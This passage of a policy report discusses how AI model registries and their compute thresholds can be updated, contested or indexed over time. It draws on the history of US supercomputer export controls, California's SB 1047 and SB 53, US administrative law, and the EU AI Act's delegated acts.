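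A short review deadline would be enough for larger updates to a model that the developer runs itself. Officials might have 30 days to object, after which the developer could release the update. If officials later found a problem, the developer could withdraw the update within a day or so. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so officials should finish their review before the developer publishes the parameters, even if that takes more than 30 days.

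## Who can change the threshold or remove an entry, and how fast?

Triggers and reviews keep individual entries up to date, but the threshold for registration also becomes outdated, as happened with US export controls on supercomputers. In the 1990s, US exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to many countries, because a fast machine could help a foreign government design nuclear weapons. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives the successive limits.

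| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1996 are for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Close allies needed no licence, and military buyers in the group faced lower limits until 2000.

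The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling every year on average. Epoch AI's trend for the largest AI training runs is more than twice as fast, at 4.6-fold a year.

Officials had to keep raising the limit because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a licence under the 1996 rule. The limit reportedly rose to 190,000 MTOPS after Intel's Itanium chip arrived, because a popular server with 32 of these chips ran at about that speed. According to GAO, the 1995 study behind the 1996 limits had already predicted that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be uncontrollable worldwide by 1997.

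The measure itself then stopped working. Buyers could link many small, legal computers into a cluster that did the work of a controlled one. MTOPS also did not measure how quickly a computer fetched data from memory or how well its processors were connected. The 1995 study had already concluded that it was a poor basis for control, and by 2001 GAO, a Pentagon advisory board and a Washington think tank had all called for it to be abolished.

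President Clinton supported ending the controls in January 2001, but a statute required him to keep them, and the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repeal in 2003. An international group of exporting countries agreed on a new formula in December 2005, a weighted count of trillions of operations a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the American export control agency, adopted it the following April. The government could change the threshold within months, but it took more than ten years to replace the measure.

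An AI law can have the same weakness. The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost condition or added a capability test.

### Amending the statute

A legislature can change anything in its own law, including the measure that the threshold uses, and courts have fewer grounds to overturn the result. But legislatures are usually slow. The EU's recent amendment of the AI Act took eight months, which is quick by legislative standards. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke (2026), and the Council of the EU's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives Parliament's position as of 16 June. The National Law Review reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July. Lawmakers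 faced a deadline, because some of the duties it postponed were about to apply.

California chose this route for SB 53 after considering a faster one. An earlier version of the bill let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with an annual report to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

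The section of the law reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the department to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider how simple each definition is, whether developers could tell before training if it covers them, and whether outsiders could verify this. It must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes.

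Compute and revenue meet those criteria better than test scores do, because nobody can test a model before training it. The department could still recommend lowering the compute threshold or adding a capability test as a second way to qualify for the list.

Public comments closed on 1 June 2026. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page that tracks the reports agencies owe the legislature, listed no filing in August, and the first report still did not appear to be out in early December. SB 53 became law in late September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Even if legislators followed the same calendar in 2027, a new threshold would apply only from January 2028, a year after the recommendation.

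The threshold is under pressure to change in both directions. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of "scope creep" as more models pass 10²⁶ operations. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" current. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) still lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make.

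### Rules made by an American agency

Congress could instead let a federal agency set the threshold. The agency would normally have to publish a proposal, take comments, respond to them and publish the final rule, then wait 30 to 60 days for it to take effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. White House review typically adds several months for economically significant rules.

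Suppose the whole process took 18 months and training efficiency improved threefold a year. A threshold that was right when the agency proposed it would be about five times too high when it took effect:

3^1.5 ≈ 5.2.

The agency could allow for this by choosing a threshold that suits the date the rule would start. Congress could also set a deadline or shorten the comment period. In emergencies, agencies can skip some steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of AI chips to China.

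#### What the courts allow

The Supreme Court made it riskier for agencies to fill gaps in statutes when it ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Under *Chevron*, judges had for decades accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, though an agency can still try to persuade them.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined "small electric motor" to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The department won because the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable. Today a court would probably decide which side had the better reading of the statute. If a statute covered "frontier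 models" without saying who defines them, an agency that set a threshold would risk a court preferring a different definition.

Congress can avoid most of this problem by expressly telling an agency to define the term and keep the definition up to date. President Biden's 2023 order gave the Commerce Department a similar instruction.

A further obstacle is the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022 when it struck down a rule on carbon emissions from power plants. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make a decision of great economic or political significance. For example, a law might require licences for frontier models and let an agency update the "technical conditions" that define them. The agency might define these models by compute for ten years, then add a capability test after someone invents a highly capable kind of AI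 that needs little compute. A sceptical court might hold that Congress had never clearly approved such an expansion.

The agency would then have to keep using an obsolete measure, as export officials did with MTOPS. To prevent this, Congress could name both compute and capability in the statute and authorise the agency to switch between them. A rule that only required developers to file would also be legally safer than a licensing rule, because a court would be less likely to see it as a major economic decision.

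These doctrines concern federal agencies, but New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services works under state law. DWT describes the department's rule-making authority as broad. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* lists updating definitions among the office's tasks, but it lists a similar task for California's department, which can only recommend changes. So it is uncertain whether New York's office could change the 10²⁶ figure by itself.

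### The European Commission's power to move its threshold

The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without a new statute by adopting a delegated act, a measure that amends limited parts of an EU law. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

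That should make the EU faster than California or an American agency, but the EU has not used this power so far. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported revising the threshold and adding a way for developers to rebut it. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

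An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which matter for capable models below the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and dozens of models were about to pass the threshold. As of early December 2026, the threshold still appears to be 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

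Updating the threshold is difficult partly because it can be outdated by being too low or too high. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI had counted above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, only two were above 10²⁶. Raising the threshold tenfold then would have freed the other 31 from the presumption of systemic risk. That would suit a law aimed at the most advanced models and spare officials from examining many ordinary ones. But DeepSeek-R1 was already well below 10²⁵, and a higher threshold would miss more models like it. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will have to rely more on designating efficient models one at a time, which makes the neglected criteria more important.

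### Could the threshold update itself?

A law could avoid repeated decisions by building updates into the threshold, for example through an index, a formula that changes the figure every year. The formula could follow the largest training run, to keep the registry focused on the newest models, or training efficiency, to keep it covering the same level of ability. The table starts both versions at 10²⁶ FLOP and uses the growth rates given earlier.

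| End of year | Fixed threshold | Follows the largest run (4.6-fold rise a year) | Follows efficiency (threefold fall a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2028 | 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

After two years, the thresholds produced by the two formulas differ by a factor of about 190. Indexing the threshold therefore does not remove the political choice, because legislators still have to decide what the registry is for when they write the formula.

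Errors in a formula can also compound. If the law assumed a threefold gain in efficiency each year and the real gain was fourfold, the threshold would be about four times too high after five years. A threshold that falls every year also covers a growing number of ordinary models.

SB 1047's equivalence clause in effect indexed the threshold without giving a number, so a law that copied the clause would also need to name an agency to publish the threshold each year.

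An expiry date, by contrast, requires lawmakers to decide again, but its effect depends on what happens if they do nothing. If the duties end, opponents only need to delay the vote, and models could go unregistered in the meantime. If the old threshold continues, as it would have under SB 1047 if the agency had missed its 2027 deadline, there is little pressure on anyone to act.

A better default would be a threshold that falls by a set amount each year unless officials publish reasons to choose another figure. Developers who thought the new figure too low would then have reason to supply evidence quickly, much as pesticide makers did once they lost their registrations for failing to respond. Officials could correct an error in the formula, and if they missed a deadline, the threshold would still fall, so the most efficient models would not go unregistered.

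### Taking a model off the list

If the Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk, Article 52 of the AI Act lets the developer request a reassessment after six months. The developer must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the model on the list, the developer can try again six months later. The article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

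As worded, this route is for models the Commission designated by its own decision. Developers whose models exceed the compute threshold can contest the classification when they file, but Article 52 gives no timetable for a later request. They could presumably still argue that newer models have surpassed theirs.

For a registry of the newest models, that argument should succeed. A relative rule could cover any model with at least half the leading time horizon on hacking tasks. If the leading horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, a model that matches the best at 14 hours would drop below the threshold in less than five months, before a European developer could ask for reassessment.

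The model would still be able to do 14-hour tasks. An absolute rule covering every model above 8 hours would track that danger by keeping the model on the list indefinitely. The relative rule instead determines where officials spend their time.

A government might stop restricting something that is still dangerous because it can no longer keep it from anyone, as happened with American export controls on supercomputers. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray computer rated at 958 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). A computer that fast was just as useful for designing aircraft in 2001, but by then mass-produced chips were about four times as powerful, so restricting exports would have cost American companies sales without protecting anybody.

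The same could happen with AI. If people can freely download several models that are as good at hacking as a closed one, heavy duties on the closed model will do little to stop attackers. But officials can also use a registry to find out who made a model, which versions exist and whom to call after an incident. That information stays useful for as long as people use the model. If officials delete the entry because rivals have overtaken the model, they lose the information and save very little work.

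The developer may also stop protecting the model. The AI Act's duties to secure a model's parameters and report serious incidents apply to models with systemic risk, so they end when the classification ends. An older model that can still cause serious harm might then be easier to steal.

The registry would work better if officials could reduce a developer's duties without deleting the model's entry. A model overtaken by newer ones could stay on the list with a short annual confirmation, security requirements and incident reporting, while its developer stopped paying for repeated full tests. Officials could delete the entry if the developer had withdrawn the model and destroyed every copy, or if their own tests showed that the dangerous ability had never existed. Nobody could show that every copy of an open-weight model was gone, so its entry might never close. Keeping that entry would cost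 almost nothing and would help officials identify modified copies.

Keeping the full duties in place for everything also creates unnecessary work. In January 2002 the United States had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, some of which were no longer advanced enough to need a licence. Raising a threshold can clear such work quickly. GAO's *Export Controls* reports that computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997, after the 1996 change. But the new rules also made exporters responsible for screening and reporting on customers, and the reports the government received were incomplete.

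### How much should officials decide for themselves?

The case for giving officials discretion is strongest when technology changes quickly. American presidents changed the supercomputer limit twice in 2000 and again in each of the next two years, and Congress could hardly have passed a new statute each time. Agencies can also hire specialists, while legislators have to cover every subject.

But these quick changes were not always well justified. GAO found that the Clinton administration had based its changes mainly on which computers were already widely available, without clearly identifying the military uses it wanted to prevent or what other countries could do with faster machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) asked for a more thorough analysis of the rise to 190,000 MTOPS under President Bush. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006)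 found that the case for the threshold under the new measure still did not fully meet the law's requirements.

Discretion also makes the rules harder to predict. A developer plans a large training run months in advance, and a lower threshold could cover a model that is already half trained. Under the classified American threshold for hacking ability, officials could change which models are covered without outsiders knowing. Publishing the reasons for each change and giving notice would solve most of these problems. A new compute threshold could apply only to training runs that begin after a stated date, with a shorter notice period if officials had evidence of an urgent danger.

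Lobbying is a problem whether an official or a legislature decides. Computer makers pressed presidents to raise the export limit, and every change in the table was upward. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that California weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. But voters can remove legislators, and a statute has to pass in public, while an official who moves a threshold may decide which companies bear a heavy burden without facing an election.

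The EU's delegated acts are a reasonable compromise, because specialists propose the figure and elected politicians can block it. An American statute could similarly set a range, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and let an agency choose a threshold within it. The agency would need to publish its evidence and could not go outside the range without a new law. The statute would also have to let the agency add a capability test, to avoid being tied to an outdated metric, as US export controls were with MTOPS.

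Registering one unusually capable model is more urgent than changing the threshold for everyone. Officials could require registration within days by issuing a decision that gives their reasons. Much like a temporary drug listing, the decision could lapse after a year unless they confirmed it on fuller evidence. The developer should be able to appeal at once, but would have to file while the appeal was pending.
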